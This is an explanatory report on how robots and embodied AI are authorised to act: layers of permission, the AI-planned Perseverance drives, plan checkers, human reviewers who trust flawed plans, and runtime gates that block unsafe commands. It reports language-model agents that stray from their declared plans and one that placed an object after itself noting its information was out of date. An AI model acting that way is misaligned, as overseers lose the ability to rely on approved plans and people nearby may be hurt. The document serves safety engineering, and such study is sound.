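# Assurance of robots and embodied AI: permission to act, and evidence from simulation and real-world trials

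## What must be settled before a robot acts

An embodied AI system is a machine with sensors and actuators in which a learned model chooses at least some of the physical actions. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe robots that already deliver packages, patrol public spaces and look after people in homes for the elderly. They also concede that the term is partly marketing, used to distinguish recent products from traditional robotics. For safety purposes, these machines differ from older robots in that nobody can write down in advance everything they will do.

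Assurance is the work of showing that a robot is acceptably safe. It has to establish who or what may permit a physical action, and on what evidence. Authorisation is the decision that a given robot may carry out a given action, or class of actions, under stated conditions.

### From instruction to movement

Suppose a warehouse robot is told to fetch a pallet, a case close to one in *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026). Software combines readings from the robot's cameras, range sensors and wheel encoders into a state estimate, which covers where the robot is, how much clear floor lies ahead and which zones of the map it may enter. A planner splits the instruction into steps, such as driving to the aisle, lining up the forks, lifting the pallet and returning. For each step, a learned function called a policy takes observations and an instruction and proposes an action, such as a velocity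 for the next moment. A low-level controller converts that velocity into motor commands and corrects them as the wheels slip or the load shifts.

Manufacturers divide this chain in different ways. Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes two models, an orchestrator that plans and an action model that moves the robot. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends the action model an instruction, such as to pack the rain jacket. The action model splits the instruction into movements lasting a few seconds each, while the orchestrator monitors whether the step has succeeded and controls when the next one begins.

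Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid controlled by three layers that run at different speeds. A slow layer interprets the scene and language. Below it, a policy turns camera images, touch and joint positions into joint targets 200 times a second. The lowest layer, a whole-body controller, sends actuator commands 1,000 times a second to keep the robot upright. Figure replaced this layer's 109,504 lines of hand-written code, which an inspector could have read, with a neural network trained entirely in simulation. Figure's main demonstration is a four-minute dishwasher run of 61 actions, but the company published neither error rates nor the number of attempts, as The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out.

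### What a vision-language-action model changes

An older industrial robot repeats motions that an engineer specified, and a tester can run through them one at a time. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. *Rho* (2026) presents a VLA that outputs a "chunk" of future actions, each a vector of up to 32 continuous numbers, which can stand for joint positions or the position of a gripper. A chunk of 16 actions would be one point in a space of up to 512 dimensions, which is too large for any list of tests to cover.

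Several current models produce the chunk by a method called flow matching. In training, as *ScaleVLA* (2026) explains, the procedure takes a demonstrated chunk A and a sample of random noise ε and mixes them:

A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network learns the direction A − ε, from the noise to the demonstration. On the robot, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the learned direction in four steps to produce a sequence of numerical commands, which the robot executes.

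*Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) notes that once the observation, instruction, model and solver are fixed, the starting noise sample alone determines the action chunk. Two runs in the same scene can therefore produce different motions. An engineer could fix the noise to get a repeatable output for an identical input, but camera images outside a laboratory are hardly ever identical. A successful trial is one draw from a distribution over movements, so it supports permission for much less than a successful run of a fixed program does. According to Or's central formal claim, an action's high probability under the policy also does not imply that it deserves authorisation.

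Chunks also create a delay between observation and movement. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), robots typically run a chunk open-loop, without adjusting it to new observations, or average it with overlapping chunks. In one benchmark, *ScaleVLA* executes eight of its sixteen predicted commands before it plans again. Remote computing adds further delay. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, runs on cloud servers, and UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* mentions the resulting latency. Anyone who permits a whole chunk therefore permits some movements based on out-of-date observations.

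### Why permission has to come first

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) contrasts a wrong answer on a screen, which a user can ignore, with a crushed hand, because a failure of judgement in the physical world may be completely irreversible. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework from Xspark AI and several Chinese universities, describes long tasks in which an early mistake in perception or planning surfaces only after contact, when few ways to recover remain.

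An immediate stop suits a stationary arm, but it can make a balancing robot fall, and a pallet robot that brakes hard with its forks raised may drop its load. So the fallback, meaning what the robot does when an action fails a check or a fault appears, must also be decided in advance.

Permission cannot be settled by listing safe and forbidden commands, because the same command can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. In Barez's kettle example, the tilt, flow rate and trajectory are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. In the warehouse, the same command to drive forward at 1.2 metres a second is routine in an empty aisle and dangerous when a worker is kneeling behind a stack of boxes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this the action-consequence gap and concludes that the command alone is never enough to judge whether an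 action is safe.

Permission then depends on the state estimate, which can be wrong. In Or's warehouse case, the estimate shows a clear path because the map is out of date or a pallet hides part of the aisle. The policy proposes a shortcut. A check on the wording of the instruction passes it, since moving to a pallet is a harmless request. The low-level controller passes the velocity because it treats the map as valid. The robot drives on, with no software crash and no alarm. This is what Or calls a silent failure, and it happens because the system lacks a check on whether the state estimate is good enough to act on.

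### Hazards of geometry and hazards of meaning

Industrial robot safety long relied on geometry. Barez writes that if engineers can map the path of an arm, they can limit its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. Robots that work beside people rely more on limits to speed and force. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) define this kind of physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of unsafe physical states. Engineers can express these states in positions, speeds and forces. Sinha and colleagues say that decades of mathematical methods based on this definition have provided strong assurances for vehicles, drones and four-legged robots.

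A household robot told to clean the kitchen could mix bleach with a cleaner that contains ammonia and fill the room with toxic gas, without hitting anything or exceeding any speed or force limit. It could also lay a blanket over a space heater, gently and without a collision, and cause a fire some time later. Both examples come from Sinha and colleagues, who use the term semantic safety for avoiding harm that depends on what things are and what they are for. They see no sharp border between semantic and physical safety. Cases differ in how much the judgement depends on context and in how long the harm takes to arrive. Sinha and colleagues consider a complete list of semantic constraints infeasible.

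The robots in that paper are hypothetical, so its examples show that such hazards are possible but not how common they are. The geometric hazards certainly remain. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after the introduction of AI-controlled robots, though that timing alone does not show that the AI caused the rise.

Researchers differ in emphasis on how far the old methods stretch. Barez wants safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. That seems correct for a heavy arm near a face, and a great advantage is that an engineer can test the layer separately. But such a layer does not help with the bleach, because some component has to recognise what is in the bottle, and that component will most likely be another learned model with errors of its own. Sinha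 and colleagues accept that the guardrails of a generalist robot may therefore need an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's range of tasks.

### The levels at which permission is given

For most robot movements, someone permits a class of actions in advance, under set conditions, rather than approving each movement. A faster mechanism then checks that the conditions hold. The pallet robot has the following layers of permission.

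| Level | Who or what decides | What the decision covers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal licence | Law and regulators | Whether a robot of this type may work among people at all | Before deployment |
| Site or mission | The warehouse operator | Which aisles, loads and hours, and whether staff may be on foot nearby | Before a shift or job |
| Plan | A supervisor, or an automatic check of the plan | This pallet, by this route, in this order of steps | Before the robot sets off |
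| Single command | A runtime gate | This velocity, given what the sensors show now | Before each command reaches the motors |
| Continuous limits | A safety filter, the low-level controller and the hardware | Speed, force and distance from people | Throughout the motion |

Approval is a person's authorisation of a proposed plan or action. A runtime gate is a component outside the policy that permits, changes, blocks or escalates each proposed action. A safety filter is a controller that makes the smallest change to a command needed to meet stated physical limits.

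Whether a person or an automatic check should handle a decision depends in large part on how quickly it must be made. A supervisor can read a plan and object that it names the wrong pallet, but can't review 200 joint targets a second. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns balance, contact and collision to automatic protection because people react too slowly, and reserves for people the ambiguous or high-consequence decisions that leave them time to think. Limited staffing is another reason to rely on automatic checks. Nomagic (2026), a warehouse robotics company, announced that its customer Brack.Alltron in Switzerland was extending the use of VLAs in live operations that include autonomous night and Sunday shifts. Few people are presumably around to approve anything on those shifts, so permission has to be built into site rules and automatic checks.

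A lower level can narrow what a higher one allows. The warehouse operator may have opened an aisle to the robot, but the gate can still hold it back because someone has walked in. A lower level cannot correct a bad decision made above it. A robot heading to the wrong pallet can pass every check on velocity and clearance, because even a dependable controller has no way to check whether the task was sensible. Gaps between levels are just as much of a problem. Or's review of eleven streams of research found none that supplies a complete boundary between a learned model's proposals and their physical execution. At the top of the table, Perlo and colleagues judge the existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient for embodied AI.

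### What could justify the permission

Developers mostly publish success rates. According to Google DeepMind figures reported in Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the model the company released in July 2026 picked up objects from a table in 68.4% of cases and from the floor in 45.7%. UA.News reports that its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, had a 96% success rate assembling car components at several Mercedes-Benz factories. Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* reports that a humanoid moved 60 containers an hour with a success rate above 90% in a trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen.

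A buyer can learn from such numbers how often a robot completes its task, but not how safely it works, because a robot can finish a task in a dangerous way or fail without hurting anyone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends that trials count unsafe successes and safe failures separately.

Scale makes the problem harder. Global Times' *Largest embodied AI robot cluster enters mass parcel-feeding duty at postal hub* reports developer Robotera's claim that 45 of its humanoids at a mail centre in Hangzhou each handle over 1,500 parcels an hour. At that rate, they would together handle at least 67,500 parcels an hour, and a mishap that happens once in a million parcels would occur about every fifteen hours. A few hundred trials without an accident provide almost no evidence about an event that rare.

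A safety case is the document that must bring the evidence together into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated operating domain. The operating domain is the set of places, tasks, objects, people and conditions that the argument covers. For the pallet robot, it might specify the particular vehicle and forks, a maximum pallet weight, dry floors, lit aisles and trained staff on foot. "Indoor operation" would be far too loose a description. With longer forks, the old evidence may no longer apply.

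Evidence about a robot's behaviour comes largely from simulation and real-world trials. In a simulation, software stands in for the robot's body and surroundings, and the policy acts on computed sensor readings. In a real-world trial, the physical robot acts in a real place. Sinha and colleagues argue that a safety case has to rely heavily on tests away from real operation, since testing safety in the real world is slow, costly and "unsafe by definition". Developers already rely heavily on such tests to measure performance. Over 90% of the evaluation episodes during the development of Gemini Robotics 1.5 took place in simulation. Google DeepMind had matched its simulated scenes to real ones closely enough that tests in both ranked models in much the same order. Such a ranking is enough to choose between versions, but it does not give the failure rate of any of them. The company still required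 real trials to determine a model's quality.

For the pallet robot, a developer could simulate a hundred thousand approaches in which a worker steps out from behind a stack, which no one would stage with real people. The developer would need to test the robot itself to learn whether its brakes hold a full load on that particular floor.

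## Approving a plan before the robot starts

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars that an AI model had drafted and engineers on Earth had approved. The case is well documented, but few other robots will operate under such favorable conditions.

### How engineers approved the Perseverance drives

A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover there in real time. For 28 years, human drivers on Earth have instead planned each route as a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions, and have learned the outcome only afterwards. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Perseverance rover for NASA, describes in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) how it had Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, choose the waypoints.

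According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude used orbital photographs and terrain slopes from digital elevation models to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path with waypoints, then criticised its draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based language that dates from an earlier Mars mission.

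The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's digital twin, a simulation that JPL keeps matched to the real rover, and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL writes that this check ensured the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic writes that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. These are separate assurances, since a command can be compatible with the flight software and still take the rover into soft sand. If JPL's narrower description is complete, the assessment of the terrain depended mainly on the people who reviewed the route.

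By Anthropic's account, those reviewers made only minor changes. Anthropic describes one, in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The rover's drivers split the route more precisely there because images from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital photographs did. Claude had not seen the ground images, although JPL's release states that it used the same imagery and data as human planners. A reviewer with only the orbital photographs would have been much less likely to make that change.

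After the review, JPL sent the plans to Mars through NASA's Deep Space Network. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* reports that human drivers set the first stretch of the second drive, using images from the rover. JPL therefore slightly overstates the AI's role when it says in its summary that the route was made without input from human planners.

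The approved plan also left some decisions to the rover. Its self-driving software may choose its own path around obstacles, but only inside areas that NASA calls keep-in zones, so the engineers had in effect approved an area of ground and a preferred route through it. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the software weighs several possible paths from moment to moment, and that the drivers can later see why it chose one. On NASA's map of the second drive, the actual track departs in places from the line through Claude's waypoints. NASA describes the two as matching very closely but does not give the size or cause of any departure.

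### Why this approval was strong, and what a home lacks

The reviewers could take their time because a rover waiting for approval stands still, and the nearest person was on average 225 million kilometres away. A delay only reduces the amount of science the rover does. The second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of less than two metres a minute, over ground that had hardly changed since the orbiter photographed it. The reviewers also knew the rover well, and JPL already used its simulator every day.

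Even so, careful human planning has failed on Mars. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out. The two successful drives show that the procedure can work, but they are a small sample, and neither JPL nor Anthropic published a comparison with routes that people had planned over similar ground.

When a household robot is about to move a pan of hot oil, a child can enter the kitchen between the approval and the first movement. The kitchen has no maintained digital twin to show that the floor is wet or the pan handle is loose. The person who approves the plan is probably untrained and impatient to eat. On a pavement, the robot's operator may be trained, but pedestrians and cyclists keep moving during the review. Waiting can also be risky if the robot is on a crossing.

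Faster planning also puts pressure on the review. JPL's engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time they spend on route planning, which would let them fit in more drives and leave them with more plans to approve. If plans take less time to draft but just as long to review properly, the review becomes the obvious place to save time.

### What exactly a person approves

An approval can cover a goal, a plan or one exact action. "Clean up after dinner" is a goal, and approving it leaves the robot to decide which objects to move, in what order and how. A plan lists the steps, such as letting the oil cool, pouring it into a jar and washing the pan. An exact action is tilting this pan over this jar now, along this path. A narrower approval leaves the robot less room to do something the person did not foresee, but someone has to be available to answer more often. JPL's engineers checked actual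 drive commands but still let the rover steer within its zones, so what they approved was between a plan and an exact action.

For the warehouse robot, a usable approval might read: "Robot 7, forks empty, may carry pallet 212 from bay 3 to aisle 12 by the east route, using the 13:50 map. This approval is valid until 14:20, or until anyone enters aisle 12 on foot."

The details about the robot and its map specify the machine state that the approver had in mind. If the forks already hold a load, or a technician has updated the software, the approver's reasons may no longer apply. The pallet, destination and route set the scope. Without them, a supervisor's approval of one short trip could serve as permission for every similar trip later. The approval expires because the aisle can change after the supervisor gives it. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in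 which a program checks a file and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. In a warehouse, a colleague who parks a trolley in the aisle has the same effect.

The approval should also cover the commands the robot will run. A supervisor who reads "collect the pallet by the east route" has approved only a summary, and the software may translate it badly into waypoints. One remedy is to store the approval with a fingerprint of the exact plan file, so that any later edit requires a new approval.

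Ratification differs from approval. An approver can still change a proposal, as the rover's drivers did beside the sand ripples. Ratification comes once the machine has a final plan, which someone entitled to do so must formally confirm before it takes effect. For example, a hospital delivery robot might plan its whole night's route, and the night manager might then confirm or refuse it as it stands. The manager might be entitled to ratify the route but not the transport of controlled drugs, for which the pharmacy would be responsible.

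In the law of agency, a person can ratify what an agent has already done on their behalf. With a robot, this would come too late, because refusing to ratify the plan cannot undo an injury. Approving the plan before the robot moves makes it clear who is responsible for it. This adds real scrutiny only if the approver has enough time and information to refuse, and in a busy workplace approval can easily become a formality.

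### Automatic checks of a plan

Software can check a plan before a person sees it, or instead of a person. Many such checkers use linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. F(p) means that p happens at some point, G(p) means that p holds throughout, and p U q means that p holds until q happens, which it must. A rule that the pallet robot must not lift before its forks are aligned would be:

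¬lift U aligned

Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, apply this idea to household robots. A language model first translates the task into a formula. For making tea, their example is:

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

In a second step, a language model goes through the plan using a sliding window of neighbouring actions. It chooses whether to keep each action, move it, remove it or add a missing step before it. The model's prompt includes the terms from the formula, but no logical procedure tests the plan against the formula. Such a test would not have helped much in the tea example, because the formula requires each event to happen but doesn't specify the order. A robot that served the cup and then heated the water would satisfy it. The software checks each formula's syntax, but this doesn't detect a well-formed formula that misrepresents the request.

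Grigorev and colleagues tested the method on plans for 71 household instructions. With Claude as the checker, order errors fell from 16.48 to 9.47 per plan, while missing actions barely changed, from 10.28 to 10.17. When they removed the translation into logic, order errors rose slightly, to 9.80, so nearly all of the benefit came from the language model. The checker's best F1 score, which combines the share of faults it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.65 out of 1.

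Those error counts can include steps that aren't mistakes, because Grigorev and colleagues compare each plan with a single reference plan, position by position. One extra step at the start shifts every later step and can count as an error each time, and a sensible alternative order also scores as wrong. The original plans also came from small models and were very poor. But missing actions are the errors to worry about before a robot moves, since the researchers include safety checks among the steps that models left out. The checker achieved almost nothing on missing actions.

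*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses the logic more strictly, for everyday planning rather than for robots. A language model extracts rules from the user's request and translates them into temporal logic, then back into ordinary language for the user to confirm one by one. A model checker, a program that examines every state a plan passes through, then tests the plan against the confirmed rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the language model tries again, up to three attempts in total. In one scenario, a counsellor has to escort family members to a room one at a time without leaving certain pairs alone together. Someone reading a long written plan can easily overlook a forbidden pair, but an exhaustive check will find it.

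That guarantee covers only the formulas that the checker receives, and a language model writes both the rules and the formal version of the plan. One of Lee and colleagues' own examples shows how the translation can go wrong. The rule is that a robot should keep cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out, but the printed formula has it clean until it finishes or its battery is *not* dead, which is already true when it starts. A user who sees only the rule in ordinary language might well confirm it.

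*VeriPlan* also lets users turn down a rule's strictness with a slider. The checker then tests that rule less often, and if a plan breaks the rule, the checker accepts the plan and notifies the user. This is sensible for a preference about meeting times, but a rule that keeps a robot away from a child should have no slider. In the evaluation, twelve participants rated the full system higher than a language model alone for perceived performance and satisfaction. Lee and colleagues did not measure how many of the resulting plans were correct.

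Language models can also check plans without formal logic. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) asked language models to find faulty steps in 100 episodes of simulated household tasks, which people had carried out by remote control. They compared the answers with manual annotations. In a single pass, four models found between 68% and 80% of the faulty steps, while a simple rule-based checker found 22%. Of the steps the models flagged, between 85% and 100% were faulty. DeepSeek-R1 raised no false alarms but missed about a third of the faults. When a second model revised the plan and the first checked it again, the best pair found 90% of the faulty steps but raised more false alarms.

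These results are good for cleaning up training data, which was the aim, but much weaker as grounds for letting a robot act. If a checker finds each fault with a probability of 0.8, and a plan contains three unrelated faults, the chance of finding all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. Many of the faults in the test were harmless, such as picking up a remote control during a cooking task, so the figures don't show how well the models would find dangerous steps. The models also flagged legitimate steps, including a second use of the same plate while setting a table.

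None of these three checkers inspects the room itself. *VerifyLLM* opens with the example of a robot that pours water into an upside-down glass, but a text-based checker can catch this error only if the text specifies which way up the glass is. The sand ripples beside Perseverance's route posed the same kind of problem.

### Whether people notice a bad plan

A person in the loop could in principle catch what the checkers miss. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. They worked on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old. Three tasks started with a flawed plan and three with a correct one. Of the four groups of participants, one could edit the plan, one could approve or correct each action during execution, one could do both, and one could do neither.

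Each participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Across the groups, calibrated trust was between 0.75 and 0.97 on tasks that started with correct plans, and between 0.03 and 0.27 on tasks that started with flawed ones. The table restates the results for participants who could not edit the plan, so they all judged the same text. The last column gives the assistant's success rate without human involvement.

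| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct outcome without human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 94–97% | 95% |
| Flight booking | Correct | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed at around 80% or above, whether the assistant nearly always succeeded or never did. The credit card task makes participants' judgment look worse than it was, because a plan that experts had marked as flawed still worked in 78% of runs. But at least four in five participants also trusted the currency exchange plan, which never worked. It put two transactions into one step, and the software could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction.

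Letting people edit the plans improved the currency plan only a little, from 2.0 to at most 2.4 on a five-point scale. Participants also damaged plans that had been correct, and average quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. They reported more mental effort and frustration. Controlling each action clearly helped only on the Japan trip, where the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions, and most runs failed even there.

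The participants were paid volunteers managing someone else's errands, and some flaws depended on a plan format they had just learned. JPL's drivers would surely do better at checking a rover's plans. But someone with a new household robot is more like the volunteers, so their approval of a well-written plan would be weak evidence that the plan is sound.

### When one approver is not enough

High-risk actions may justify a second approver. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a given flaw with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability p². If they tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation ρ, the probability is:

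p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing the flaw (p = 0.2) and their errors are uncorrelated, both miss it 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 raises that to 12%. If four people in five would accept the plan, as with the currency exchange, even two independent reviewers would both accept it 64% of the time.

A second approval is most useful when the second reviewer has different information from the first. For a robot that handles chemicals, one person could check the sequence of steps while another goes to the shelf and reads the labels. Two supervisors who look at the same summary will probably make most of the same mistakes. Each reviewer should also decide before seeing the other's answer. Extra approvals take time, and a firm that requires two for every trivial movement will teach its staff to approve plans without reading them. It makes sense to reserve second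 approvals for actions that are hard to reverse or could seriously injure someone.

### Whether the machine follows the approved plan

Execution can fail even when the plan is correct and the approver is attentive. A study by He and colleagues examined 717 cases in which the final plan had received the highest quality score. The result was wrong in 235 of them, about a third, almost always because the software chose the wrong details for an action or failed to produce a valid one.

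Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*, had three language models write plans for simulated household tasks, web browsing and software repair. A generic program then carried out each task one action at a time, with the plan available as text but not enforced. A rule-based verifier counted the plan as followed if every step it could score occurred in the declared order, even with extra actions in between.

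On the household tasks, the models followed between 21.5% and 27.4% of their plans. The rate fell sharply as plans got longer. It was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps, 5% to 21% for six or seven, and close to zero for longer ones. Oota and colleagues give the range for three of the four benchmarks as 22% to 45%, although their detailed results include one model at 12.1% on software repair. On the fourth, a set of web tasks, the rates were mostly higher.

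How much weight these figures can bear depends on the verifier, and here the evidence is shaky. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.35. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If both people had judged half of the plans as kept, a kappa of 0.35 would mean they agreed on about 68% of the runs, compared with 50% by chance. The verifier agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.31 and 0.34. Oota and colleagues take that as support for the verifier. But the two people's weak agreement also means there was no firm human standard to measure the verifier against, so the exact percentages deserve little trust.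 Noise is less likely to explain the steep decline with plan length, although a longer plan also gives a strict verifier more chances to find a missing step.

The disagreement is a practical problem for approval. If two careful readers cannot agree on whether a machine followed its plan, a supervisor and a manufacturer are unlikely to agree after an accident. Some departures from the plan are also desirable, since a robot should go round a spilled drink even if the plan has it drive straight on. NASA's keep-in zones deal with this by defining in advance which departures the approval covers, and anyone can check on a map whether the rover stayed inside.

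Better execution software can enforce a plan's order. Oota and colleagues built separate programs for four types of plan, including one that breaks a task into subgoals and assigns them in turn. On the household tasks, the DeepSeek model's success rate rose from 48% with the generic program to 84% with the subgoal program. Their best method reached 92%, but it carries out several complete plans and then keeps the most promising run. This is possible in a simulator, which can reset the kitchen between attempts, but a real robot cannot undo an attempt in which it dropped a dish.

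In the same study, a language model scored the quality of each household plan, and its scores had almost no relation to success, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. The model may have been a poor judge, but its scores and the volunteers' misplaced trust both suggest that how good a plan looks is a bad guide to what will happen.

### Robotaxis and permission within seconds

Robotaxi companies have to obtain human judgement while traffic moves around the vehicle. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described how it does this in a 2024 post about what it calls fleet response. When the car's software cannot resolve a scene, such as traffic cones that leave it unclear which lane is closed, the car can send a question to a remote worker. The worker sees live images from the car's cameras and can answer the question, indicate a lane or propose a path. Waymo says that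 the worker doesn't drive the car, and that the software uses the answer as one input alongside its sensor readings and keeps control throughout.

The worker approves only one manoeuvre in one scene, and the vehicle can still reject a proposed path if its sensors detect a pedestrian the worker missed. This suits a connection that may lag or drop out, because a worker steering the vehicle remotely would be reacting to delayed images.

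It does less to protect against a wrong answer to a factual question. If the worker wrongly confirms that a lane is open, the software may accept the answer as fact, much as the warehouse robot relied on its outdated map. Automatic checks on each command may still prevent a collision with something the sensors can detect, but they may not show that the lane leads into a closed work site.

A worker's approval may also be out of date by the time it arrives. The worker might need ten seconds to understand the scene, and a cyclist at five metres a second covers fifty metres in that time. A careful design would tie each answer to the images the worker relied on, and discard the answer if the scene had changed or a few seconds had passed. The car also needs somewhere safe to wait, because it may block an ambulance if it stops in a live lane to ask for permission.

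## Checking each proposed action before it is carried out

Nobody can approve the hundreds of commands a second that a moving robot may issue, so checking them is the job of the runtime gate. In a review of May 2026, Or writes it as a function:

ρ = G(a, s, C, e)

Here a is the proposed action, such as a velocity or a short path, s is the estimated state of the robot and its surroundings, and C is the set of constraints in force. For the pallet robot, C might contain a load limit, a minimum clearance and a list of aisles closed today. The evidence e is used to judge how far to trust the other three. It includes sensor health, the uncertainty of the state estimate and any sign that the scene is unlike the policy's training data.

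The gate's output ρ is one of five decisions: authorise the action, modify it (for example, by lowering the speed), block it, start a fallback such as a controlled stop, or escalate the decision to a person. Blocking is not enough if the robot is already moving, because something has to replace the withheld command.

Or is also the founder and chief executive of State16, a company that works on detecting physically inadmissible robot behaviour before a machine executes it. The review's conclusion that robots need an independent layer of this kind therefore suits Or's business. The review contains no experiment. Its formulas are useful as definitions, and readers can check their logic, but they are not evidence that any particular gate works.

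### Seven checks on one command

Suppose the pallet robot's policy proposes driving down an aisle at 1.2 metres a second. In Or's scheme, the gate authorises the command only if it passes seven checks.

The check on meaning tests whether the action fits the request and whether its likely outcome is acceptable. Driving to a pallet passes easily, but pouring one bottle into another might fail, depending on how the bottles are labelled.

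State validity means that the state estimate is good enough for the particular action. An error of ten centimetres hardly matters in an open aisle, but matters a great deal when the forks enter a pallet. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) had a language model control an indoor robot with an arm. They warned the model in its prompt that any description of the scene can go out of date after the robot moves or a person intervenes, and told it to locate objects again after driving. But a prompt cannot block an action. The failures they had observed included cases in which the model's output said that its information was out of date and the model placed the object anyway, which a separate check could have prevented.

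A movement is physically feasible if it stays within the machine's physical limits on reach, load, speed, braking and clearance. Place and site rules then determine whether a feasible movement is allowed there at that time. For example, if a supervisor's approval lapses when someone enters aisle 12 on foot, the check against these rules has to enforce the lapse.

The timing check applies the other checks to the near future, since a path that is clear now may not be clear in two seconds. It also covers the gate itself, because a correct refusal is useless if it arrives too late for the robot to stop.

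The gate must also check that a safe fallback exists before it authorises an action. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, give the example of a robot that abandons a request while it is holding a full container. The robot still has to find somewhere safe to put the container, so the gate should check that such a place is within reach before the robot lifts it.

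Finally, the gate must be able to record what the sensors showed, what the policy proposed, which constraints and software versions applied, and what the gate decided and why. Without this log, investigators would have no way to tell after an accident whether the fault lay in the policy, the map or the gate.

Requiring an action to pass all seven checks increases the chance that a valid action is interrupted. If each check wrongly failed 1% of valid actions, and these errors were independent, the gate would interrupt 1 − 0.99⁷ of them, or about 6.8%. For this reason, Or proposes measuring the share of valid actions that a gate interrupts, as well as the share of invalid ones. However, the proposed formulas count modifying, blocking and escalating as interventions but leave out falling back, so a gate that correctly brought the robot to a safe stop would appear to have missed the danger.

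### The worst-case rule

The state estimate is never exact, so a careful gate checks an action against every state that the sensor readings leave possible. Call that set of states U. Each constraint becomes a number c_k(a, s), which is zero or negative when action a satisfies constraint k in state s. The gate then takes the largest value over all the states in U and all the constraints:

q(a) = max_{s ∈ U} max_k c_k(a, s)

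The gate authorises the action only if q(a) ≤ 0, so it refuses if the action would break even one constraint in one possible state. As uncertainty grows and U includes more states, q(a) can rise but never fall, so poorer sensing can only make the gate stricter.

For the pallet robot, the most important constraint is that it must be able to stop in the space available. Its stopping distance is:

d_stop = vτ + v²/(2b) + m

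The robot's speed v is 1.2 m/s. The delay τ between sensing something and starting to brake is 0.25 s, the braking deceleration b is 1.6 m/s², and the safety margin m is 0.2 m. The robot travels 0.30 m before the brakes act and 0.45 m while braking, so the total with the margin is 0.95 m.

In Or's example, an obstruction leaves only 0.8 m of clearance that the robot can rely on, so the gate must refuse the command. That figure could come from a measurement of 1.0 m with a possible error of 0.2 m. A check that used the measurement alone would pass the command, because the stopping distance of 0.95 m is less than 1.0 m, but the worst-case rule uses 0.8 m and stops it. The gate could also modify the command by reducing the speed to 1.0 m/s, which shortens the stopping distance to about 0.76 m and fits within the clearance.

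The required distance depends heavily on the assumed delay and braking. If the delay doubles to half a second, the robot needs 1.25 m. If a heavy load halves the deceleration, it needs 1.40 m. A gate that uses the wrong value for either will get the distance wrong on every command.

The rule can also be too strict to be practical. A person could be standing behind any corner in a warehouse, and a robot that allowed for this at every corner would barely move. Engineers therefore have to leave some possibilities out of U, and the rule gives no protection against those.

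### How an out-of-date map defeats the check

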